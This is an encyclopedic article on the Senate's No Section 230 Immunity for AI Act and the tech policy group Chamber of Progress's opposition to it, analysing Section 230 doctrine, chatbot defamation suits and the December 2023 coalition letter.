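# Chamber of Progress's opposition to the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

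## Section 230, the bill and the trade group

The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act was a United States Senate bill that would have stopped online services from using Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields them from liability for other people's content, as a defence in cases involving generative AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it as S. 1993 on 14 June 2023. Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by technology companies, opposed it. In December 2023 the group signed a coalition letter that the think tank TechFreedom organised against the bill, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). Two days after the letter's date, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked Hawley's attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote.

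### What Section 230 protects

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court ruling that treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy employed "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines. Another court had refused to hold a rival, CompuServe, liable for statements on its boards. A service that moderated its forums could therefore face more legal risk than one that did not. Representative Chris Cox, who sponsored the provision with Ron Wyden, called the Prodigy ruling "backward", as the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* recounts.

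Section 230's main protection is subsection (c)(1), codified in the U.S. Code under *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It says that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives multiple users access to a server, and courts have applied the term to Google, Meta and web hosts. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions that must all hold for the protection to apply: the defendant provides or uses such a service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from somebody else. If a person posts a false accusation of theft on a neighbourhood forum, the victim can sue the poster but ordinarily not the forum.

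Most of the hard cases concern the last condition. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that a company can be both an interactive computer service and an information content provider. A newspaper's website, for example, is protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. For material in between, many courts ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what is unlawful about the content, as opposed to displaying or arranging it. The best-known example involves Roommates.com, a site for people seeking flatmates. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how a federal appeals court let the site keep its protection for an open text box in which users described the flatmate they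 wanted, even if some of them wrote discriminatory things. The site lost protection for search and email systems that it had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects services and users from liability for restricting access, voluntarily and in good faith, to material they consider obscene, harassing, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Courts have denied this defence to companies that removed content for anticompetitive or pretextual reasons. Subsection (c)(1) has no good-faith condition, and since *Zeran v. America Online*, an influential 1997 appeals ruling, courts have read it to cover a publisher's usual decisions, including the decision to withdraw content. A company that takes down a post can therefore often rely on either provision, and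 (c)(1) is easier to satisfy.

Much of Section 230's value to a defendant is that it can end a lawsuit early. A company can ask the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone, before the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, which is where costs mount. Without the statute, many companies would still have a First Amendment defence, but a court would then have to decide whether the Constitution protects the particular speech. Section 230 bars a claim against a publisher whether or not the speech was unlawful. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that this difference makes dismissals under Section 230 quicker and more certain. The advantage shrinks when the parties disagree about who developed the content, because the material contribution test depends heavily on the facts.

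Section 230 already has exceptions. It is no defence to a federal criminal prosecution, and it does not affect intellectual property or communications privacy law. States may enforce their own laws only if those laws are consistent with it. In 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims, and S. 1993 borrows heavily from that exception's wording.

### The text of S. 1993

The one-page bill, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), would add one exception and one definition to Section 230. The exception would cover civil claims and criminal charges under federal or state law when the defendant provides an interactive computer service and the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. Subsection (c)(2)(A) would be the only part of Section 230 that could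 still limit those claims and charges.

Section 230 already does not block federal prosecutions, so the bill's practical effect would be on civil suits and state criminal charges. Under the 2018 carve-out, a plaintiff or state prosecutor must point to conduct that violates named federal laws on sex trafficking or prostitution. The carve-out in S. 1993 depends on the technology involved rather than the kind of wrong, so defamation, negligence, fraud and housing discrimination would all qualify. The 2018 law also stated that it applied to conduct from before its enactment. S. 1993 has no clause on timing, so courts would have had to decide whether it applied to older chatbot output.

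The carve-out applies only to providers, although subsection (c)(1) protects both providers and users. Someone who reposts a chatbot's false claim about a neighbour could still invoke (c)(1), while the company that ran the chatbot could not.

"Provision" covers a company such as OpenAI offering ChatGPT to the public. "Use" is broader and covers a shopping site that runs a language model to summarise customer reviews, even if another firm built the model. The Congressional Research Service noted that the bill would remove immunity in "any claim involving a provider's use of generative AI". The clause does require the use or provision to be "by the interactive computer service". On a natural reading, a forum that hosts an image a user made elsewhere with another company's tool has neither used nor provided the AI, and so keeps its immunity. But the word "involves" sets no threshold, so a plaintiff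 could defeat the Section 230 defence without showing that the AI wrote the unlawful words or caused the injury.

Keeping (c)(2)(A) only partly protects moderation. If a forum uses a language model to screen posts and is sued by someone whose post the model removed, it could still defend the removal as a good-faith decision, but it could no longer use (c)(1), which does not require good faith. If the model lets a defamatory post through and the victim sues, (c)(2)(A) would not apply because the forum restricted nothing. To use (c)(1), the forum would have to argue that its use of the model was not part of the conduct underlying the claim.

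The bill's definition of generative AI is equally broad, covering any system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. It applies based on what the system can do, regardless of what it did in the disputed case. If a search engine's chatbot copied a defamatory sentence word for word from a website, the company would have a good argument under existing law that the sentence was someone else's. Under S. 1993, that argument would be unavailable because the system was capable of writing something new. Because the list of media ends in "and", a defendant could argue that the definition excludes a model that produces only text, but a court would probably reject that reading as defeating the bill's purpose. The bill sets no minimum size for the company or the model.

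The bill is broad, but it would only remove a defence. It would create no new offence or tort (a civil wrong that entitles the victim to damages). A person suing over a chatbot's false statement would still have to prove every element of defamation, and the company could still argue that the First Amendment protected the output. The Congressional Research Service illustrated the general point with copyright, which Section 230 has never covered and where plaintiffs must still prove infringement. It also listed a different option for Congress, a new right to sue over harm from AI output with its own elements for the plaintiff to prove, which Hawley and Blumenthal did not adopt.

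### The sponsors' reasons

The press release from the office of Senator Josh Hawley, one of the bill's sponsors, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), said the bill would strip AI companies of immunity and "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue" in federal or state court. The bill's text only removes the immunity. The ability to sue would follow from that, but only for people who already have a claim under some other law.

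The release used deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as its example of harm. According to the release, ordinary people could suffer "life-destroying consequences" for things they never said or did, and companies complicit in this should answer for it in court. Hawley said, "Victims deserve their day in court." Blumenthal argued that companies should take responsibility for business decisions while they are still developing their products. The bill would address only part of this harm. Section 230 already does not protect people who make malicious deepfakes from liability for their own content, and a site that only hosts a deepfake would probably keep its protection. The bill would mainly remove protection from the company whose tool produced the image, and the victim would still need a law that makes the company liable for what a customer did with the tool.

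The release's descriptions of existing law are also in tension. Its opening said that the bill would "clarify" that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, which implies that the companies never had the protection. Further down, it said that the bill "strips" the protection from them. Axios' *First look*, a report on the day of introduction, found legal experts divided, and no court had ruled on the question by the end of 2023. If Section 230 already covered chatbots, the bill would have taken away a substantial defence; otherwise, it would have spared plaintiffs an argument they were likely to win anyway.

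Four weeks earlier, on 16 May 2023, the bill's sponsors had led a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as its senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which software trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading words that ChatGPT had written. He then named Section 230 as one of the "past mistakes" that Congress should not repeat, according to the rush transcript that Justin Hendrix published as *Transcript* (2023).

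Several senators shared that regret. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said Congress had in effect absolved a young industry of liability and that he was not sure he was happy with the outcome. Lindsey Graham described a mother who complained three times to a social media company about an app that others used to bully her child. The child died by suicide, and the family could not sue. Marcus answered that there was "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content", which is close to the legal question courts would face.

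Graham then asked Altman whether OpenAI claimed that Section 230 applied to its tool. Altman replied that Section 230 was not the right framework and that a "totally new approach" was necessary. When pressed, he said he did not think the company was claiming any such protection. Asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue under existing law, he said the question was beyond his expertise. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) reported that when Hawley asked a similar question, Altman answered that OpenAI could already face suits under some laws and that clearer ones would "definitely" be good. These answers helped the sponsors politically, since the head of the best-known AI company was not asking for Section 230 protection. They settled less about the law, because Altman spoke for only one company and had told Durbin that the people who use AI tools, and those who build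 on them, bear responsibility too. Axios doubted that he would accept unlimited liability.

### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a "center-left tech industry policy coalition", began work in March 2021. Its first corporate partners included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber. Its founder and chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, had led Google's policy and external affairs team, run government relations for the scooter company Lime and worked for Democrats in Congress, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021).

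On 20 June 2023, the week after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice (2023), another trade association, filed a brief supporting Apple in its antitrust dispute with Epic Games. A footnote names 30 of Chamber of Progress's partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta; delivery and ride-hailing companies such as DoorDash, Lyft and Uber; the self-driving firms Cruise, Waymo and Zoox; and several cryptocurrency businesses, among them Coinbase and Ripple. OpenAI and Microsoft are not on the list, but Google was already offering its chatbot Bard to the public, and many of the others ran services that could adopt generative AI and so come within the "use" half of the carve-out.

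According to the same brief, the partners fund the group but have no seats on its board, no vote on its positions and no veto over them. The group adds that it does not speak for individual companies and holds to its principles when partners disagree. On this account, which is the group's own, its opposition to S. 1993 is not evidence that Google or Meta also opposed the bill. Even without a partner vote, the group is not disinterested, because its income comes from companies with a direct stake in online liability law. The brief does not give the amount each company pays.

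Chamber of Progress had already been involved in a Section 230 case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. It filed a Supreme Court brief arguing that algorithmic moderation protects online communities. The press release, Chamber of Progress' *Amicus brief*, also mentions a letter in which the group and Advocates for Youth urged the Justice Department to support Google, arguing that a ruling against the company could endanger access to reproductive health information in some states. The Court decided the case two days after the Altman hearing, without interpreting Section 230.

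In a statement on the hearing, *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, Kovacevich said that lawmakers had begun to grasp the possible risks of AI but had "less vision" for the good it could do, and he pointed to uses in public health, finance and climatology. Chamber of Progress had written to members of the subcommittee that week, asking Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, guardrails on AI, and action to ensure that discriminatory AI models did not harm people or leave them behind. The statement did not mention Section 230 or liability, though the group's legal advocacy counsel, Jess Miers, was by then arguing publicly that the law should cover ChatGPT.

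## Whether Section 230 already covers chatbot output

Jess Miers set out her legal argument in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, which Techdirt published in March 2023, three months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993. It replied to *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, by the technology policy scholar Matt Perault, which had appeared in Lawfare the month before. Miers wrote in the first person, and the article did not mention her employer. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*, which found her case persuasive, identified her as Chamber of Progress's legal advocacy counsel. Her article is evidence of what the group's lawyer thought, but it does not commit the group to that view.

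### Miers's argument in 2023

Miers started from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, an appeals court ruling that set out a three-part test for Section 230 protection. She expected the dispute over ChatGPT to be about the third part, whether the content came from someone else.

There, Miers relied on the material contribution test. She read the Roommates.com decision to mean that a website does not become a co-creator even when it augments what other people supply. The site kept its Section 230 protection for its open "additional comments" text box because it did not ask anyone to write something discriminatory there. Miers called such a box a neutral tool, regardless of what users type in it.

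She then turned to search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court protected the short extracts that Google automatically generates for its search results. An extract is arguably new content, but Miers says it derives entirely from the page it describes. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a man objected to search results and suggested search terms that linked his name with the word "criminal". The court protected the search companies from liability for both. It reasoned that an automatic suggestion shows only that other websites and users have already connected the name with the term.

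Miers placed ChatGPT in the same category. Citing the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, she described it as a program that continues a piece of text in a reasonable way, based on the text of billions of web pages. She argued that it responds only to prompts from users, who are information content providers under the statute, and that it draws on third-party material. She also said that nothing in the service encourages unlawful queries and that OpenAI had added guardrails so that ChatGPT would refuse them. She therefore compared ChatGPT to the blank box at Roommates.com and called turning a query into an answer "simply an algorithmic augmentation" of other people's content.

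The search cases apply more easily when a chatbot retrieves existing content than when it invents something. Google's extract in *O'Kroley* came from a web page, and the suggestions in *Obado* reflected links that other people had made. When a chatbot makes up an accusation, there may be no such page or person behind it. One Techdirt reader asked Miers what would happen if a model took a pattern from one context, applied it to another and reached a conclusion that nobody had posted. She replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that the better argument is that content creation rests with the user who wrote the query. She said "who knows" what would happen if an AI system began acting without human prompting.

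That reply relies heavily on the prompt. The box at Roommates.com displayed the words the user had typed, whereas a chatbot usually displays words the user has never seen before.

Miers still expected AI companies to face an "uphill battle" in court. Judges had begun to let plaintiffs sue over the defective design of online products, as in *Lemmon v. Snap*, and she thought it would be dishonest to ignore those cases. In *Henderson v. Public Data*, another appeals court had allowed liability for activities that go beyond a publisher's traditional editorial functions, and she warned that future courts could put anything done by algorithm in that category. She also accepted that Section 230 would probably be unavailable if OpenAI hard-coded unlawful answers into ChatGPT.

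On policy grounds, she doubted that the many independent programmers offering ChatGPT-like products could cope with the lawsuits that Section 230 normally prevents. Their tools' output depends on what users type, so without the law these developers would have to anticipate every query that could cause harm. She also said that losing the protection could discourage companies from building guardrails, which would let people deliberately prompt a model to produce unlawful output and then sue over it.

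The guardrail argument is hard to accept. Prodigy had a reason to stop moderating because moderation helped make it liable. But a chatbot company without Section 230 would face claims over its output with or without guardrails, and effective guardrails would reduce the number of claims. Contrary to Miers, Perault predicted that liability would push engineers to design safer products. He shared her concern about small companies, and she quoted him on it at length.

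### The case against coverage

Perault relied on the words "in part" in the definition of an information content provider. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a language model plays no part in developing the text when it drafts something at a user's request or summarizes search results. By contrast, Twitter does not draft its users' tweets, and most Google results only point to existing websites. Perault allowed that a company might keep its protection if it used a model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

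Justice Neil Gorsuch had made a similar, nonbinding suggestion that week during Supreme Court oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said artificial intelligence that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, agreed with Perault. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* reported this with some surprise, but still sided with Miers. Cox said the law protects a company only if it did not help create or develop the content, so when ChatGPT creates something that is later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), the interviewer asked him about a real case in which ChatGPT had claimed that a named law professor sexually harassed a student, and had cited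 a Washington Post article that did not exist. Cox answered that Section 230 "clearly would not protect that". In September, Wyden and Cox (2023) published *The authors of Section 230* under a headline that called AI "uncharted territory".

Their agreement does not bind judges, who must apply the words Congress enacted, not what two of its members said about them 27 years later. But Cox's reading follows the statutory definition closely, and Miers needed several steps of analogy to get around it.

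The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that the statute probably does not apply. He also said that immunity for the company would leave some victims with no one to sue. The victim of a libel on a forum can at least sue the person who posted it, but a user who asks a chatbot an innocent question and gets a libel back has defamed nobody. Volokh answered the remixing argument by saying that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have come across, and that this has never excused them from defamation. A lawyer for the activist Robby Starbuck later repeated that answer in the Daily Journal.

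*Sorry Sydney*, a paper by the technology advocacy group Public Knowledge, called it "disingenuous" to treat language models as mere publishers of third-party content, given how thoroughly they transform their training material. At most, the group wrote, the people who wrote that material, the company and perhaps the user are co-creators. Even then, the company would be partly responsible, which is all the definition requires.

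Perault feared that this result would lead companies to restrict their products or withdraw them from some states. He proposed a separate law that would give language models a narrow immunity for about two years while researchers gathered data on the harm the models do. He and Miers disagreed more about what the statute means than about what Congress should aim for.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host, filed the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output in June 2023, suing OpenAI in Georgia. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* reports that the journalist Fred Riehl had given ChatGPT a link to a complaint and asked for a summary. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed the complaint against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer and chief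 financial officer. Walters had never held either post and had no part in the case. He sued even though Riehl did not publish the story.

Miers, posting on social media under her own name while she worked for Chamber of Progress, argued that Riehl's prompting had helped create the false story. This applies her theory that the person who writes the query is responsible for creating the content. The story would not exist without Riehl's request, but he had supplied only a link and asked what the document said. The embezzlement, the job titles and the accusation against Walters all came from the model. The material contribution test depends on who was responsible for the unlawful element, so *Walters* is a poor case for her theory. A case in which a user told a chatbot to write a false accusation would support it much better.

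She also objected that S. 1993 would stop courts from ever testing the defence. That is correct, because the bill would make subsection (c)(1) unavailable in any claim involving a provider's generative AI, so no judge would need to decide whether the user, the company or the people who wrote the training data had created the output. How much would be lost depends on how likely the defence was to succeed and how often companies would have used it.

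In *Walters* itself, Miers expected the complaint to fail "without needing to even reach the 230 issues". She was right. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, the ABA Journal reported. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out three grounds, none of which is Section 230:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so here.
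- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. The judge rejected his argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable however careful it was. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert on its efforts to reduce errors.
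- **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He had not made the retraction request that punitive damages required.

Miers had also predicted that the case would fail on the pleadings, before the expensive exchange of evidence, but it lasted almost two years. By Goldman's count, OpenAI's defence team included at least six lawyers from three firms. OpenAI could afford that, but the cost of winning such a case could ruin a small developer. In this respect the outcome supports Miers's policy argument, although it did not test her legal one.

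### Court rulings to December 2026

The clearest ruling on generative output is *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors who had lost money in a scheme to inflate a Chinese penny stock sued over the Facebook and Instagram ads that drew them in. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes one ad that appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a stock-tips group. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images around an advertiser's message.

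On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports his reasoning: the scammers' input prompted the tools to produce the wording, but the wording was "still the creation of Meta". This comes close to directly rejecting Miers's argument about prompts, even though the scammers wanted a fraudulent ad and supplied its central message, contributing far more than Riehl did with his prompt.

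On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified similar ads. Section 230 applied because the scammers alone had made the content. The two decisions place the boundary of Section 230 protection roughly where Perault did in 2023, between promoting other people's words and writing new ones.

*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. The ruling came from one trial judge, who assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and it concerned an advertising tool, not a chatbot. In March, the plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements. In June, the same judge dismissed the case, reasoning that this argument made it a securities fraud suit, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law. No appeals court has reviewed the March ruling in this case.

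Courts have reached different results in other cases. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a California federal court held that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring. S. 1993 would have withdrawn subsection (c)(1) in a case like that one. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court denied protection to an algorithm that had recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, although a user had made the video. As late as August 2026, Crowell & Moring said courts had not settled whether Section 230 covers features that rely on generative output.

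The delay is partly because chatbot companies have mostly relied on defenses other than Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, and Google after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. In its motion to dismiss, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported that a federal judge let the suit proceed in May 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the judge found a plausible duty of care based on the foreseeable risks of human-like chatbots. The companies settled the case in 2026, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

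*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also invoked Section 230, but its main defence was about causation.

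Google did not invoke Section 230 even in a defamation case, where it would matter most. Starbuck sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) rejected Google's motion to dismiss in July. Google had argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, shown that Google knew they were false or was reckless about it, or shown damage. It accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Google also relied on *Walters*, but the judge replied that the Georgia court had decided that case on an evidentiary record, which the Delaware case did not yet have. A successful Section 230 defence would have ended the suit at this stage. The opinion gives no reason why Google did not raise one, but Google may have thought it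 would lose or may not have wanted to risk an adverse precedent.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff's reply opposed a First Amendment defence.

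Many newer claims would be difficult to fit within Section 230 on any reading. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its products, and a company's statements about its own products are not third-party content. Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is close to the case Miers left open in 2023, where a system acts without a human prompt. Many of the private suits in California now proceed together, so one court there could decide the questions they share.

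### Miers's change of view

By January 2026 Miers had left Chamber of Progress and was a law professor at the University of Akron. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she described chatbots as "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers". She argued that chatbots do more than remix third-party content because their output expresses the developers' own editorial framing, which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now agreed with Perault's reading of the statute.

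Her new account suits the First Amendment defence that the companies have preferred in court. That defence is stronger if output expresses a developer's editorial choices, but it then becomes harder for the developer to argue that somebody else supplied the content.

Miers found it hard to justify liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. She expected that generative AI would eventually need its own form of immunity, designed for output with several authors. Perault had proposed a temporary version in 2023. Reason accepted that Section 230 may not protect AI companies in most cases, but called a blanket exclusion like S. 1993 a big mistake because responsibility varies with the user's request and the developer's safeguards. It wanted courts to work out those differences.

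## The December 2023 letter on liability and speech

Chamber of Progress formally opposed S. 1993 by signing a six-page coalition letter to Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, dated 11 December 2023. Hawley was about to "hotline" the bill, which means notifying Senate offices and asking whether any senator would object to passing it without a recorded vote. The signers called the bill a "heavy-handed overreaction" and asked Congress for something more precise.

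### The signers and their position

The published copies of the letter list different signers, probably because some groups joined late. The R Street Institute's copy, *S. 1993, "No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act"* (2023), lists ten organisations: Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom, R Street itself, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Copia Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Americans for Prosperity and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. TechFreedom, which organised the letter, named thirteen in its press release the next day, adding the Association of Research Libraries, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Software & Information Industry Association. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) announced on 12 December that it had joined, and CCIA's copy (2023)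 lists fourteen.

Civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks outnumber trade associations among the signatories to every version of the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as industry lobbying. That mix also makes it weaker evidence of what Chamber of Progress itself thought. The contact for questions was Ari Cohn, TechFreedom's free speech counsel, and the letter does not identify which arguments, if any, came from Chamber of Progress.

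Searches found no separate Chamber of Progress statement on S. 1993. The group's *Other Resources*, an incomplete list of its publications up to July 2024, includes nothing on the bill. In a September 2023 letter to Schumer about AI regulation, the group's vice president for technology policy praised him for inviting small companies such as Hugging Face to a forum and did not mention Section 230 (Bagchi, 2023). The group did comment publicly on other bills. It criticised an attempt by Hawley and Durbin to fast-track the STOP CSAM Act, which would let people sue platforms for hosting child sexual abuse material, and in its *New Bill Would Sunset Section 230* (2024), Kovacevich accused House leaders of "holding Section 230 hostage". Its public campaign against S. 1993 therefore looks small, although a list of publications would not show private lobbying.

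The signers took no side on whether Section 230 already covers chatbot output, and wrote that even the law's supporters disagreed. One footnote cites Miers's Techdirt article for the view that chatbots resemble search engines, and the next cites Wyden, Cox and Perault for the opposite view. The signers also mentioned a middle position, that the answer depends on how someone uses the tool. They objected that S. 1993 would end this debate before any court had ruled.

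That neutrality made room for groups that did not share Miers's theory. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) argued that the law protects a company whose AI aggregates existing information, even if defamatory, but not one whose AI fabricates harmful content. On that view, OpenAI would have had no Section 230 defence in *Walters*. EFF still wanted courts, not Congress, to resolve the cases in between.

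Chamber of Progress was similarly cautious in its own name when it commented in April 2024 on a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal to penalise companies that supply tools for impersonation scams. In *FTC Notice of Public Comment*, Miers (2024), signing as the group's senior counsel, told the agency that Section 230's application to generative AI "remains uncertain". She still cited her 2023 article and argued that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. But she accepted that a developer might be contributing materially if it trained a model specifically to impersonate someone for exploitative purposes.

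### Liability for tools and posts

The signers mainly objected that the bill was too broad. They argued that its definition of generative AI, which depends on what a system is "capable of generating", could cover predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spellcheckers. NetChoice had raised the same problem when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill. Its *Lawmakers' Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation* warned about autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. It also called the definition circular, quoting it as "an artificial intelligence system that generates [media]", which leaves out the requirements that the media be novel and that a person supply the prompt or data. The phrase "artificial intelligence system" would have been a better target, because the bill never defines it.

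Whether the definition covers a writing aid depends on how the aid works. A phone keyboard that uses a language model to suggest the next few words probably qualifies, as does a grammar tool that rewrites sentences. A spellchecker that looks up each word in a dictionary and offers the nearest match is much less likely to qualify, because it produces nothing novel. Still, the signers were right that the bill goes well beyond chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley's office had described it as stripping immunity from "AI companies", but the text applies to any interactive computer service that uses or provides generative AI.

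A company does not lose its immunity merely by falling within the definition. The carve-out applies only when "the conduct underlying the claim" involves generative AI. The signers claimed that a social media platform could face liability for all its users' posts simply because it offered predictive text. But if someone types a libel unaided and the victim sues the platform, the underlying conduct is publishing that post, and a suggestion feature the writer never used is not part of that conduct. The official summary, U.S. Congress' *A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*, similarly refers to "the conduct giving rise to the liability". Courts need not follow the summary, but it matches the natural reading of the text.

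The objection is stronger when someone has used the tool. If someone writing a libelous post accepted one harmless word the tool suggested, the victim could argue that the conduct involved the platform's AI. Under the material contribution test, a court would ask whether the suggestion helped make the post unlawful. S. 1993 has no such requirement. A platform that uses a generative model to decide which posts to recommend would be in an even worse position, since the victim may be suing over the recommendation itself.

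The signers acknowledged that the carve-out covers only AI used or provided "by the interactive computer service". They said this limit would not help a platform with its own AI tool, because users can save the tool's output and post it later, and the platform cannot reliably recognise it. They concluded that such a platform would have to drop its tools or risk liability for every post, which they called tantamount to repealing Section 230. This overstates the effect, because a platform's uncertainty about where a post came from would not remove its protection for posts that its tool had no part in. The two sides could still argue over a post's origin, though, and that would cost money.

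The letter is most persuasive on the cost of litigation. The signers borrowed a phrase from the Roommates.com ruling, "death by ten thousand duck-bites", to describe what services face when they cannot get cases dismissed early. Under S. 1993, they argued, a plaintiff could plausibly allege that AI was involved and then use the expense of litigation to extract a settlement. In CCIA (2023), the association's president, Matt Schruers, said that even the possibility of AI use could expose services to meritless suits. A bare possibility should not be enough, because federal judges can dismiss a complaint that lacks plausible factual allegations, but many plaintiffs could meet that standard by pointing to the AI features a platform advertises. The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta's tool had helped write the fraudulent ads; under S. 1993, they might have needed to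 allege only that the tool had retouched a picture.

### The musician and the reposted libel

To show how the bill would misplace liability, the signers imagined a musician who uses a platform's generative AI tool to produce a song with synthesized vocals. The musician writes all the lyrics, which contain damaging lies about a real person.

Under existing law, the platform has a good defence. The lies came from the musician, who is the information content provider, and having a synthetic voice sing them does not make them any more false. The platform could probably have the suit dismissed early under subsection (c)(1), leaving the victim to sue the musician. If the tool had made up the lies when the musician asked it to write the lyrics, the defence would be much weaker, as *Bouck* suggests.

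Under S. 1993, the platform would lose (c)(1) immunity even though the musician wrote every word, because its AI was involved in producing the song. Subsection (c)(2)(A) would not help, since the platform removed nothing. The signers added that the platform could lose immunity even if the tool had not synthesized the vocals, because the tool was capable of doing so. This is only partly right, because what the tool can do determines whether it is generative AI, but the conduct must still involve it. The victim has an argument if the tool produced the backing track, but almost none if the musician recorded the whole song elsewhere and only uploaded it.

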